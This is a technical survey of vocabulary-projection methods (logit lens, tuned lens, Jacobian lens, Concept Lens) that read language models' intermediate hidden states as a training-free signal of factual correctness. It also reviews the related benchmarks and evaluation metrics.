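# Projecting a Language Model's Intermediate Hidden States onto Vocabulary Tokens as a Training-Free Signal of Factuality

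## Hidden states, output words and what counts as factual

A language model computes how probable each possible next word is for a given piece of text. It does this in a series of layers, and normally converts only the last layer's result into scores for words. Vocabulary projection applies this conversion, or a modified form of it, to the results of earlier layers. Since about 2023, researchers have used these intermediate scores as evidence of whether an answer is factually correct, without training a separate classifier.

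*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of a model that answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state, but still gives the correct answer, Olympia, a high probability. The final probabilities don't show how each answer's probability changed across the layers. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses the same question to illustrate what the earlier layers might add. In its drawing, "Seattle" has about the same probability at every layer, presumably because a well-known city fits the grammar of the sentence, while the probability of "Olympia" rises as the upper layers contribute more factual information. If correct answers tend to rise like this and wrong ones don't, the rise is useful evidence that the final probability leaves out. The drawing is a schematic, though, so how often real models behave this way has to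 be measured.

### From text to the next token

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA-2, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens; LLaMA-3 has about 128,000. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of further layers (32 in the smallest LLaMA-2) then updates the vector at each position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one such update as

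$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream.

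This additive design makes vocabulary projection possible. A state after layer 20 has the same number of entries as a state after layer 32, and Chuang and colleagues point out that the additions make the states change gradually. The model's output layer can therefore take either state as input, which is the idea behind the logit lens, the simplest vocabulary projection. The scores from layer 20 may not mean much, though, because ordinary training only rewards good predictions from the last layer.

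The output layer consists mainly of the unembedding matrix $W$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying $W$ by the last hidden state at the last position gives one raw score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(v \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W h_T^{(L)}\big)_v = \frac{e^{\,w_v \cdot h_T^{(L)}}}{\sum_u e^{\,w_u \cdot h_T^{(L)}}}$$

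where $L$ is the number of layers and $w_v$ is the row of $W$ for token $v$. (LLaMA models also rescale the final state just before this multiplication, a normalisation step that the formula omits.) Suppose that only three tokens were in play and that "Seattle", "Olympia" and "Spokane" had logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0. Softmax would give them 57%, 35% and 8%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the model would write "Seattle" every time, append it to the text and move on to the next token. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, and would produce "Olympia" about one time in three.

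Near misses of this kind seem to be common. On questions drawn from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, Tao and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions and among the top five tokens for 57.9%. They counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so some of those matches are probably accidental.

### Factuality, faithfulness and hallucination

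A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent, grammatical content that is either factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. The term covers failures of factuality, which is agreement with facts about the world, and of faithfulness, which is agreement with a text that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an unfaithful summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized reported that the agency approved it in 2019.

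That summary is also false, so the example doesn't separate the two properties. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives an example that does separate them, in which a passage names the previous holder of an office and the question is who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage is faithful but wrong, while giving the new holder's name may be correct but is not supported by the passage.

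Work on vocabulary projection mostly concerns factuality. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines "hallucination" as output that does not match world knowledge. It sets aside a rival definition, output that departs from the model's own "inner belief", because people still dispute what such a belief is and how to measure it.

### Missing, unused and wrongly learned facts

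A wrong answer can arise because the model never stored the fact, stored it but failed to produce it, or learned a falsehood. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates the first two cases and finds that the second is common across models and datasets. The standard account of learned falsehoods is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" when the training text makes it likely, as with popular myths. In its example, the largest GPT-3 model says that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while the smallest makes a true but uninformative remark about glass.

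Using a model's hidden states to correct an error works only when the model has learned the right fact but fails to output it. If the model never learned the fact, no layer contains it, and if training instilled a myth, the layers may well encode that myth with full confidence. Chuang and colleagues concede that their method "cannot correct misinformation acquired during training", and Chen and colleagues say the same about errors in the training data and outdated facts. Detection can work in more cases than correction, because weak traces of an answer might indicate that the fact is missing even though they can't supply it. Learned myths and unused knowledge can also overlap, since training text often contains both a myth and its correction, and a model can learn both.

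Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how much knowledge models hold but fail to use by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually reproduce it when given the original article up to the point where the answer appears. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it, two of which asked for the subject given the answer. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without writing out intermediate reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since encoding requires success on one of two tasks and knowing requires success on all four. But the gap was much wider for rare facts than for popular ones, which the definitions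 alone would not explain.

Those tests measure only what models write. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared scores based on output probabilities with scores from a classifier trained on hidden states, using three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. For each question, they measured how often each method scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The classifier did better in all three models, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The improvement was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which matters here because much of the early work on projection used Llama models.

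### What "training-free" means

A training-free method here means one that fits no classifier and changes none of the model's weights, though it may still need labelled examples. Huang grades methods by the preparation they require. T0 methods use existing components as they are, T1 methods estimate statistics or choose settings from calibration examples, T2 methods fit an auxiliary predictor, and T3 methods update the model itself. T0 and T1 methods are training-free. Layer contrast chooses words by comparing the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's. It falls under T1 because Chuang and colleagues picked the range of candidate layers on validation data.

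The main alternative that also uses hidden states is a trained probe, such as the classifier Gekhman and colleagues trained on about 2,000 questions with answers labelled right or wrong. A probe can find whatever pattern best separates right answers from wrong ones, even one with no obvious link to any word, but someone has to collect the labels and retrain it for each model. Simhi and colleagues found that different models hallucinate on different examples, so labels gathered from one model may not work for another.

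Another option is to sample several answers and see whether they agree. Unlike vocabulary projection, this works even when a company exposes only the model's text. But each extra answer requires another round of generation, and agreement is weak evidence because, as Huang notes, a model can consistently repeat a widespread misconception. Sampling can also miss knowledge entirely. In 9% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though that answer never appeared in 1,000 samples.

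### Entropy and AUROC

Several projection scores use entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy of four items is highest, at 1.39 (using natural logarithms), when each has probability 0.25. It is 0.17 when one item has probability 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each. Chen and colleagues compute entropy over the tokens of the prompt, and other methods compute it over layers, so the items need not be words.

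Researchers usually measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order (0.6 against 0.7 is not), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For a score such as entropy, where low values are supposed to indicate a correct answer, researchers reverse the order first. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't measure how many errors a detector would catch at the cut-off a user chooses.

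### The benchmarks

TruthfulQA is the most common test in this literature. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories, to draw out imitative falsehoods, and they discarded many candidates that GPT-3 consistently got right. The questions are therefore deliberately hard, and a model's score on them is a poor measure of its everyday error rate. The reference answers are also open to dispute, since an outside checker disagreed with 7% of a sample of 100.

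In the multiple-choice version the model writes nothing. Researchers compute how probable it finds each reference answer, and Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, describe the three resulting scores:

- MC1 has one correct option per question and measures how often that option gets the highest probability.
- MC2 allows several correct options and measures their combined share of the probability given to all options.
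- MC3 also allows several, and measures whether the correct ones rank above the wrong ones.

If two true answers have likelihoods of 0.03 and 0.01 and two false ones have 0.04 and 0.02, MC2 is 0.04 out of 0.10, or 40%. MC1 is zero because a false answer has the highest likelihood. A tiny change in the likelihoods can flip MC1 here while barely changing MC2.

In the open-ended version, the model writes an answer and a judge rates it on truth and informativeness. Lin and colleagues count an answer as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always said "I have no comment" would score 100% on Truth and 0% on Info. Truth\*Info corrects for this by measuring the share of answers that are both true and informative. It is not the product of the two percentages, despite the asterisk. For LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues report 62.5% Truth and 69.0% Info, whose product is 43%, but a Truth\*Info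 of only 31.7%. With layer contrast, the same model's Truth fell to 56.4% while its Truth\*Info rose to 49.1%, because it declined to answer much less often.

The original study used human raters as judges. Most later work used GPT-3 models fine-tuned to imitate them. Da Silva and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer offers these models, so newer open-ended scores need a different judge and may not be comparable with the old ones.

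FACTOR, introduced by Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, tests longer passages. For each item, they kept one sentence of a real text as the true completion and had a language model write three false variants with small edits, such as changing the year of a judge's appointment from 1985 to 1987. A model passes an item if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, and guessing would score 25%. The benchmark has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from expert answers. The news articles postdate the training data of the models in the original study, so those models could not have chosen correctly just by recalling the article.

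TriviaQA and Natural Questions are collections of short factual questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, with documents containing evidence for the answers. Natural Questions, which Google researchers published in 2019, consists of real search queries. Chen and colleagues test models on both without supplying outside documents, and report exact match and F1. Exact match requires the full reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer is "Wole Soyinka", the answer "Soyinka" fails exact match but has an F1 of 0.67.

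Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test methods for editing facts inside a model. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a prompt with a true answer and a false one, such as "Rome" and "Manila" for "Fabrizio Spada passed away in". Each record also marks the subject of the sentence, so researchers can inspect the hidden state at that point. Meng and colleagues chose false answers that start out with low probability, so telling "Rome" from "Manila" is easier than catching an error the model would make by itself. The true answers are also an imperfect reference, because some prompts have more than one acceptable continuation. Chen and colleagues cite "The twin city of Boston is", where the reference answer is "Athens" and LLaMA-2 continued with "a popular tourist destination".

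## Applying the output layer to earlier layers

The logit lens applies a model's own output layer, unchanged, to a hidden state from an earlier layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 using GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-2's intermediate predictions move fairly steadily towards its final one. On some other models the logit lens produces mostly nonsense, and researchers have proposed two main corrections, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens.

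### The calculation

The logit lens reads the state $h_T^{(l)}$, which the model holds at position $T$ after layer $l$, in four steps:

1. Take the state that would normally go on to layer $l+1$.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation. In LLaMA models, this divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix $W$.
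4. Apply softmax to the resulting logits.

As a formula,

$$P^{(l)}(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_T^{(l)})\big)_v$$

At the last layer, applying the output layer gives the model's ordinary output. The method needs no training, calibration text or labels, so it falls under T0 in Huang's grading. It also works at every position in the prompt, including the words of the question.

Suppose hidden states have two entries, the vocabulary has three tokens, and there is no normalisation. The rows of $W$ are (1, 0) for "Olympia", (0, 1) for "Seattle" and (−1, −1) for "the". After a middle layer, the state is (0.5, 1.5). Later layers add (2.0, 0.5), which makes it (2.5, 2.0).

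| Vector | Logits | Olympia | Seattle | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle state (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 1.5, −2.0 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Added by later layers (2.0, 0.5) | 2.0, 0.5, −2.5 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Later state (2.5, 2.0) | 2.5, 2.0, −4.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

The lens ranks "Seattle" above "Olympia" in the middle layers and below it in later ones. The later layers raised the logit for "Seattle" from 1.5 to 2.0, but its probability fell by almost half because the logit for "Olympia" rose more. A drop in a token's probability therefore doesn't show that any layer lowered that token's logit.

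In real models, the normalisation step keeps differences in vector length from distorting the comparison between layers. Of two vectors pointing in the same direction, the longer one produces larger logits and therefore sharper probabilities. Dividing each state in the example by its root mean square would lower the later state's probability for "Olympia" from 62% to 54%.

### Why the output layer can read earlier states

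Belrose and colleagues express the model's final output as a function of any intermediate state. The output layer receives that state plus the sum of the updates that later layers add to it. The logit lens sets this sum to zero, so it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing. This prediction will be close to the real output when the remaining updates are small, or when they mostly strengthen tokens that already score highest.

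The transformer architecture does not guarantee that projecting intermediate hidden states onto the vocabulary will give meaningful results. A network could rotate its hidden states at each layer and undo the rotations just before the output. Its answers would be the same, but projections from the middle layers would be meaningless. Residual connections make this less likely because each layer adds an update to its input. Existing directions persist unless an update changes them, and rotating the whole vector would require a large and precise update. A direction that favours "Olympia" at the output will therefore often favour it several layers earlier.

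The same additive structure lets researchers project a single attention or feed-forward output instead of the whole residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, point out that this structure lets them split a final prediction into contributions from individual components. The middle row of the table is one such projection. It measures which tokens an update pushes up or down, whereas projecting the stream measures which tokens lead once everything so far has been added. The update favours "Olympia" by 81% to 18%, but if the middle state had been (0.5, 4.0), "Seattle" would still have led after the update was added.

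Logits, unlike probabilities, add up across components, at least without normalisation. In the table, 0.5 plus 2.0 gives 2.5 for "Olympia". Normalising a component's output by itself also discards its size, so a tiny update can look as decisive as a large one. Dividing every component by the scale of the full state avoids this.

### When layers use different coordinates

The logit lens fails when an earlier layer represents the same information in different coordinates from the output layer. Suppose a layer in the example stored the two entries in the opposite order, and a later layer swapped them back. A state that ends up favouring "Seattle" would then be (1.5, 0.5) at that layer, and the lens would give "Olympia" a probability of 72%.

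Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such a mismatch by comparing the covariance of hidden states (how much each entry varies and which entries vary together) across layers. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their covariances, and the last layer often differed sharply from those just before it. A few entries with very high variance worsened the mismatch. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance there and in later layers.

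The effect on readings varied by model. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on Belrose and colleagues' example passage. For BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. This is a serious problem for any factuality signal based on a sudden rise in an answer's probability, because the rise may occur where the model retrieves the fact or where the hidden states become aligned with the output layer.

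The logit lens is also biased toward some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many passages and compared the averages with those of the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits, and a gap of 4 bits means that a token's average probability is typically off by a factor of 16. By the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their comparison differed by only 0.0068 bits. A difference between "Olympia" and "Seattle" at one middle layer may therefore reflect the lens's bias more than the question. Comparing the same token across different prompts is safer, because a constant bias affects both readings.

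### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' correction is to translate each state into the output layer's coordinates before projecting it:

$$P^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_T^{(l)} + b_l)\big)_v$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$, which can rotate, stretch or mix the entries of the state, and its own vector $b_l$, which adds a constant. In the swapped example, an $A_l$ that exchanges the two entries would fully correct the reading. Training starts with an $A_l$ that leaves the state unchanged, then adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ so that the projected distribution matches the model's final distribution on ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

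The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth tested, and it greatly reduced the constant preferences for particular tokens. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with a loss of at most 0.3 bits per byte of text. Training the lens requires no labels for correct and incorrect answers, but it does fit an auxiliary predictor, so the tuned lens belongs in Huang's T2 category and falls outside this report's definition of training-free.

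The tuned lens can predict the final answer before the hidden state contains it, because it is trained to reproduce the final output and can use any early clue that correlates with that output. The clearest evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to work out an intermediate step, "Mars", before giving the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" as the top token from 38% of the way through the network, while the logit lens showed "Mars" first and "red" later.

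Gurnee and colleagues also found that in roughly the first third of the network, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$. This vector is the same for every input, so the better predictions at those depths mostly reflect which tokens are common in general. A tuned lens is also trained to show the model's final answer as early as possible, which creates a risk when judging factuality. If the model is going to answer "Seattle", the lens could hide a trace of "Olympia" in the middle layers.

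### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also multiplies the state by a matrix, but they calculate the matrix from the model instead of training it to make predictions.

A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output entry changes per unit change in each input entry. Suppose adding 0.01 to the first entry of a middle-layer state changes the final state by (0.02, 0.005). The first column of the Jacobian is then (2, 0.5). Repeating this for every entry of the middle-layer state gives the full matrix, which approximates how the remaining layers transform small changes to that state. A change at position $t$ can also affect the final states at later positions, because attention carries information forward.

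For each layer, the J-lens averages these matrices:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right]$$

The average covers every starting position $t$, the same and every later position $t'$, and a collection of 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The reading is then

$$P^{(l)}_{J}(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_t^{(l)})\big)_v$$

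If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens reduces to the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) calls the computation of $J_l$ "lens fitting" and notes that each reading afterwards takes only one matrix product. The J-lens counts as T1 because fitting estimates an average and trains no predictor. At least one uncertainty score for detecting wrong answers already uses the J-lens.

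Averaging over many unrelated prompts is meant to separate a concept from its use in a particular prompt. When a question asks for the colour of a planet, increasing the "Mars" content of a state will make "red" more likely. In most other contexts, it will mainly make the model more likely to write "Mars" at some point. Averaging dilutes the first effect and keeps the second, so a high score for a token means that the state would tend to make the model produce that token, now or later, in a typical context.

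Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts where they knew which unstated concept the model had to compute to reach its answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than either of the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and word association, but substantial for the other four sets, which included multilingual prompts and poetry. The J-lens outperformed both other lenses even when its average was computed from only 10 prompts. The researchers chose only concepts that are single tokens, which suits all three lenses, and that differ from the output, which puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage.

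The J-lens gives noisy, mostly uninterpretable readings in roughly the first third of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, puts the most informative range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38–92% of the depth. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the next token. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the noise in early layers comes from the model itself or from a failure of the lens. They also found the logit lens "quite useful in practice" and say it shows much of the same content as the J-lens in the layers where it works.

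### Answers longer than one token

All three lenses score single tokens, because the unembedding matrix has one row per token. Many answers are longer than one token. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. Researchers can score the first token alone, but "San" does not distinguish San Francisco from San Diego.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) illustrates the problem with a prompt that describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should arrive at "black hole" first. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token would fit "black coffee" equally well. Adding or averaging the directions for the separate tokens doesn't solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues also found that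 averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens did not help.

Concept Lens, Gong and colleagues' method, first takes high-ranking tokens as possible beginnings and has the model complete them into phrases. It then places each phrase in a fixed sentence, records the hidden states, and measures how closely their direction matches that of the original state. In tests on 2,400 prompts and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, Concept Lens ranked the intended phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it used the J-lens and 54.5% when it used the R-lens, another token-level lens. The comparison method, which Gurnee and colleagues built by averaging the hidden states that precede each word on a fixed list, reached 21.7%. These rates are somewhat generous because a prompt counted as a success if the phrase reached the top ten at any one layer in the middle range.

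Most of the failures came from the first stage. When Gong and colleagues added the correct phrase to the candidate list themselves, the second stage ranked it in the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. That is encouraging for work on factuality, where researchers often want to score an answer they already have. However, the test concerned intermediate concepts and didn't compare true answers with false ones.

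### Checking the readings against other methods

Another method, Patchscopes (2024), reads a hidden state by inserting it into a separate prompt and letting the model's remaining layers turn it into text. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to check the logit lens while models wrote step-by-step solutions. At the end of each step, they projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary and recorded the probability of the correct answer's token, to estimate whether the model had already settled on that answer.

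The logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6% of steps at mid-depth and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens did not. Only the logit lens found it in 0.0% of steps at mid-depth and 1.5% at the final layer. This suggests that a positive logit-lens reading is fairly reliable, while a negative one is weak evidence that the answer is absent.

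But Patchscopes is an imperfect reference. The inserted state passes through more layers, which may compute an answer that the state did not yet contain. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can also override the inserted information. So some of the logit lens's apparent misses may be false positives from Patchscopes. Li and colleagues found closer agreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens, at 99.2% or more in four combinations of model and benchmark. They only checked whether both lenses placed a step on the same side of a threshold, so this doesn't show that the lenses gave similar probabilities.

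An independent test by an amateur researcher was less favourable to the J-lens. It compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The main test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model. In the medium model, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and roughly tied at the other. In the early layers of the small model, the typical rank of that token was in the thousands with the J-lens and between 1 and 43 with the logit lens. Computing the J-lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference.

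Gurnee and colleagues had found the same weakness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. They call this "a feature rather than a defect" because they designed the lens to show concepts the model might express later. For example, a lens that recovered the next token perfectly would never show "Mars" on their "Mars" prompt.

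This defence doesn't cover all of the GPT-2 results, because the replication also tested tokens up to five positions further on, and the J-lens did worse there too. On GPT-2 medium, its deficit was larger for the more distant tokens than for the nearest one. This result is harder to dismiss because the J-lens averages over effects on later positions. It still isn't a test for unspoken concepts, which by definition don't appear in the following text. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and such small models may do little of the multi-step computation that the J-lens is supposed to reveal.

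For factuality, the appropriate test of a lens depends on which hidden state the method reads. Just before the answer, the candidate's first token is a possible next token, so next-token recovery is a reasonable test and the GPT-2 result counts against the J-lens. At the words of the question, the answer may still be several tokens away, so a good lens has to recover words that come later. Success at predicting the next token is only weak evidence that a lens can do this.

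The GPT-2 experiments also showed how a ranking test can mislead. The J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers once the researcher kept only the largest 1% of entries in each J-lens matrix. But it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas. Common tokens are often correct predictions, so a lens can score well even when its output doesn't depend on the prompt. The same could happen with factual questions if the answers are often large cities or famous people.

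### What the average Jacobian approximates

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, published a mathematical analysis of the J-lens in August 2026. They compare it with the best linear prediction of the model's later final states from an intermediate state. If $f$ is the function that maps an intermediate state $h$ to the average of those later states, and if $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, then

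$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The left side is the average sensitivity, which the J-lens uses. The right side is the slope that least-squares regression would find. For other distributions the two can differ. For example, if $h$ is a single number and $f(h) = h^3$, the sensitivity is $3h^2$. When $h$ has a standard Gaussian distribution, the average sensitivity and the regression slope are both 3. When $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average sensitivity is still 3, but the regression slope is 1 because the line passes through $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$.

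A second source of error is that even the best linear map can't reproduce a non-linear function. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and found that they shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. One explanation for the noise in early layers is therefore that more non-linear steps follow them, and a single average matrix describes those steps badly. This suggests that the noise is at least partly a failure of the lens, although early states may also contain little that corresponds to words.

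Whether the gap between the two slopes is an error depends on what the lens is for. Yan and colleagues treat the regression slope as the ideal and call the difference bias, but Gurnee and colleagues prefer sensitivities because regression picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept. Their lens for longer words, which resembles a regression, sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens did. If the J-lens matched the regression slope exactly, it would probably have the same problem.

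Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one just after it, so the J-lens gives a lot of weight to the immediate future. Others involve positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average number of places per prompt where the right intermediate concept appeared in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1. The gain was uneven, and on multi-step factual questions, the set closest to factuality, the average fell slightly from 16.6 to 16.4.

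### From a high rank to what the model uses

A token can rank highly in a hidden state without affecting the answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an interpretability tool for non-experts, points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10. The model may also rely on information that never appears among the top tokens.

Testing whether the model uses a hidden state requires changing it. In activation patching, researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt into another and see whether the output changes. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, applying the output layer to the layer-20 state at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris". The state evidently carries enough information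 to change the answer, but the new answer had ranked only third. Patching also replaces the entire vector, so it can't show that the part readable as "Paris" caused the change.

Li and colleagues tried a narrower test. They subtracted the direction of the answer's token from the state at four strengths and reported the one with the largest effect. A strength of 1 removes the component along that direction, but a strength of 10 leaves a component nine times as large as the original, pointing the opposite way. A change at the higher strengths shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model depended on the amount originally present.

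Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept's direction with another's and left the rest of the state unchanged. When they asked the model to think of a sport, replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction changed its reply from "Soccer" to "Rugby". On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. By this measure, the logit-lens and tuned-lens directions had a smaller but real effect, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes those two lenses as largely useless for interventions.

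Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part made up of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. The part of a state that the lens can read can therefore have a large effect on the model's output despite accounting for little of the variance. But most of the state lies outside that part, so it may still contain a fact that the lens doesn't show.

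How much the readable part matters also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of middle layers. Even with the widest range, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score stayed close to normal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model may therefore pick a true answer from a list without relying on the content these lenses decode, so conclusions about projected states drawn from multiple-choice benchmarks may not hold for open-ended questions.

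## What projected states show about a model's stored facts

Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary often produces words related to the subject of a prompt well before the model answers. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used such projections to work out how a model gets from "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model had completed correctly. Later researchers applied similar tools to wrong answers, and their results suggest that hidden states are better evidence that a model is recalling something about the subject than that its answer is true.

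### How a fact moves through the layers

In Geva and colleagues' account, feed-forward networks in the early layers first enrich the subject by adding many related attributes to the hidden state at the last token of its name. That token is the first that can draw on the whole name, because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

To measure enrichment, they projected the state at that token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", the tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the share at other positions. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward networks to zero reduced the share by about 88%, while setting attention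 outputs to zero in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

Part of the rise could occur because the logit lens is more accurate on later states. Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains all of it, because the share kept rising in the last few layers, where the projection is most reliable. But the measure counts words related to the subject, whether or not they are true answers. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A score based on these projections could therefore favour a wrong answer because it is related to the subject.

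Attention then brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position of the prompt, and later extracts the matching attribute from the subject. Geva and colleagues inferred this order by preventing the last position from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

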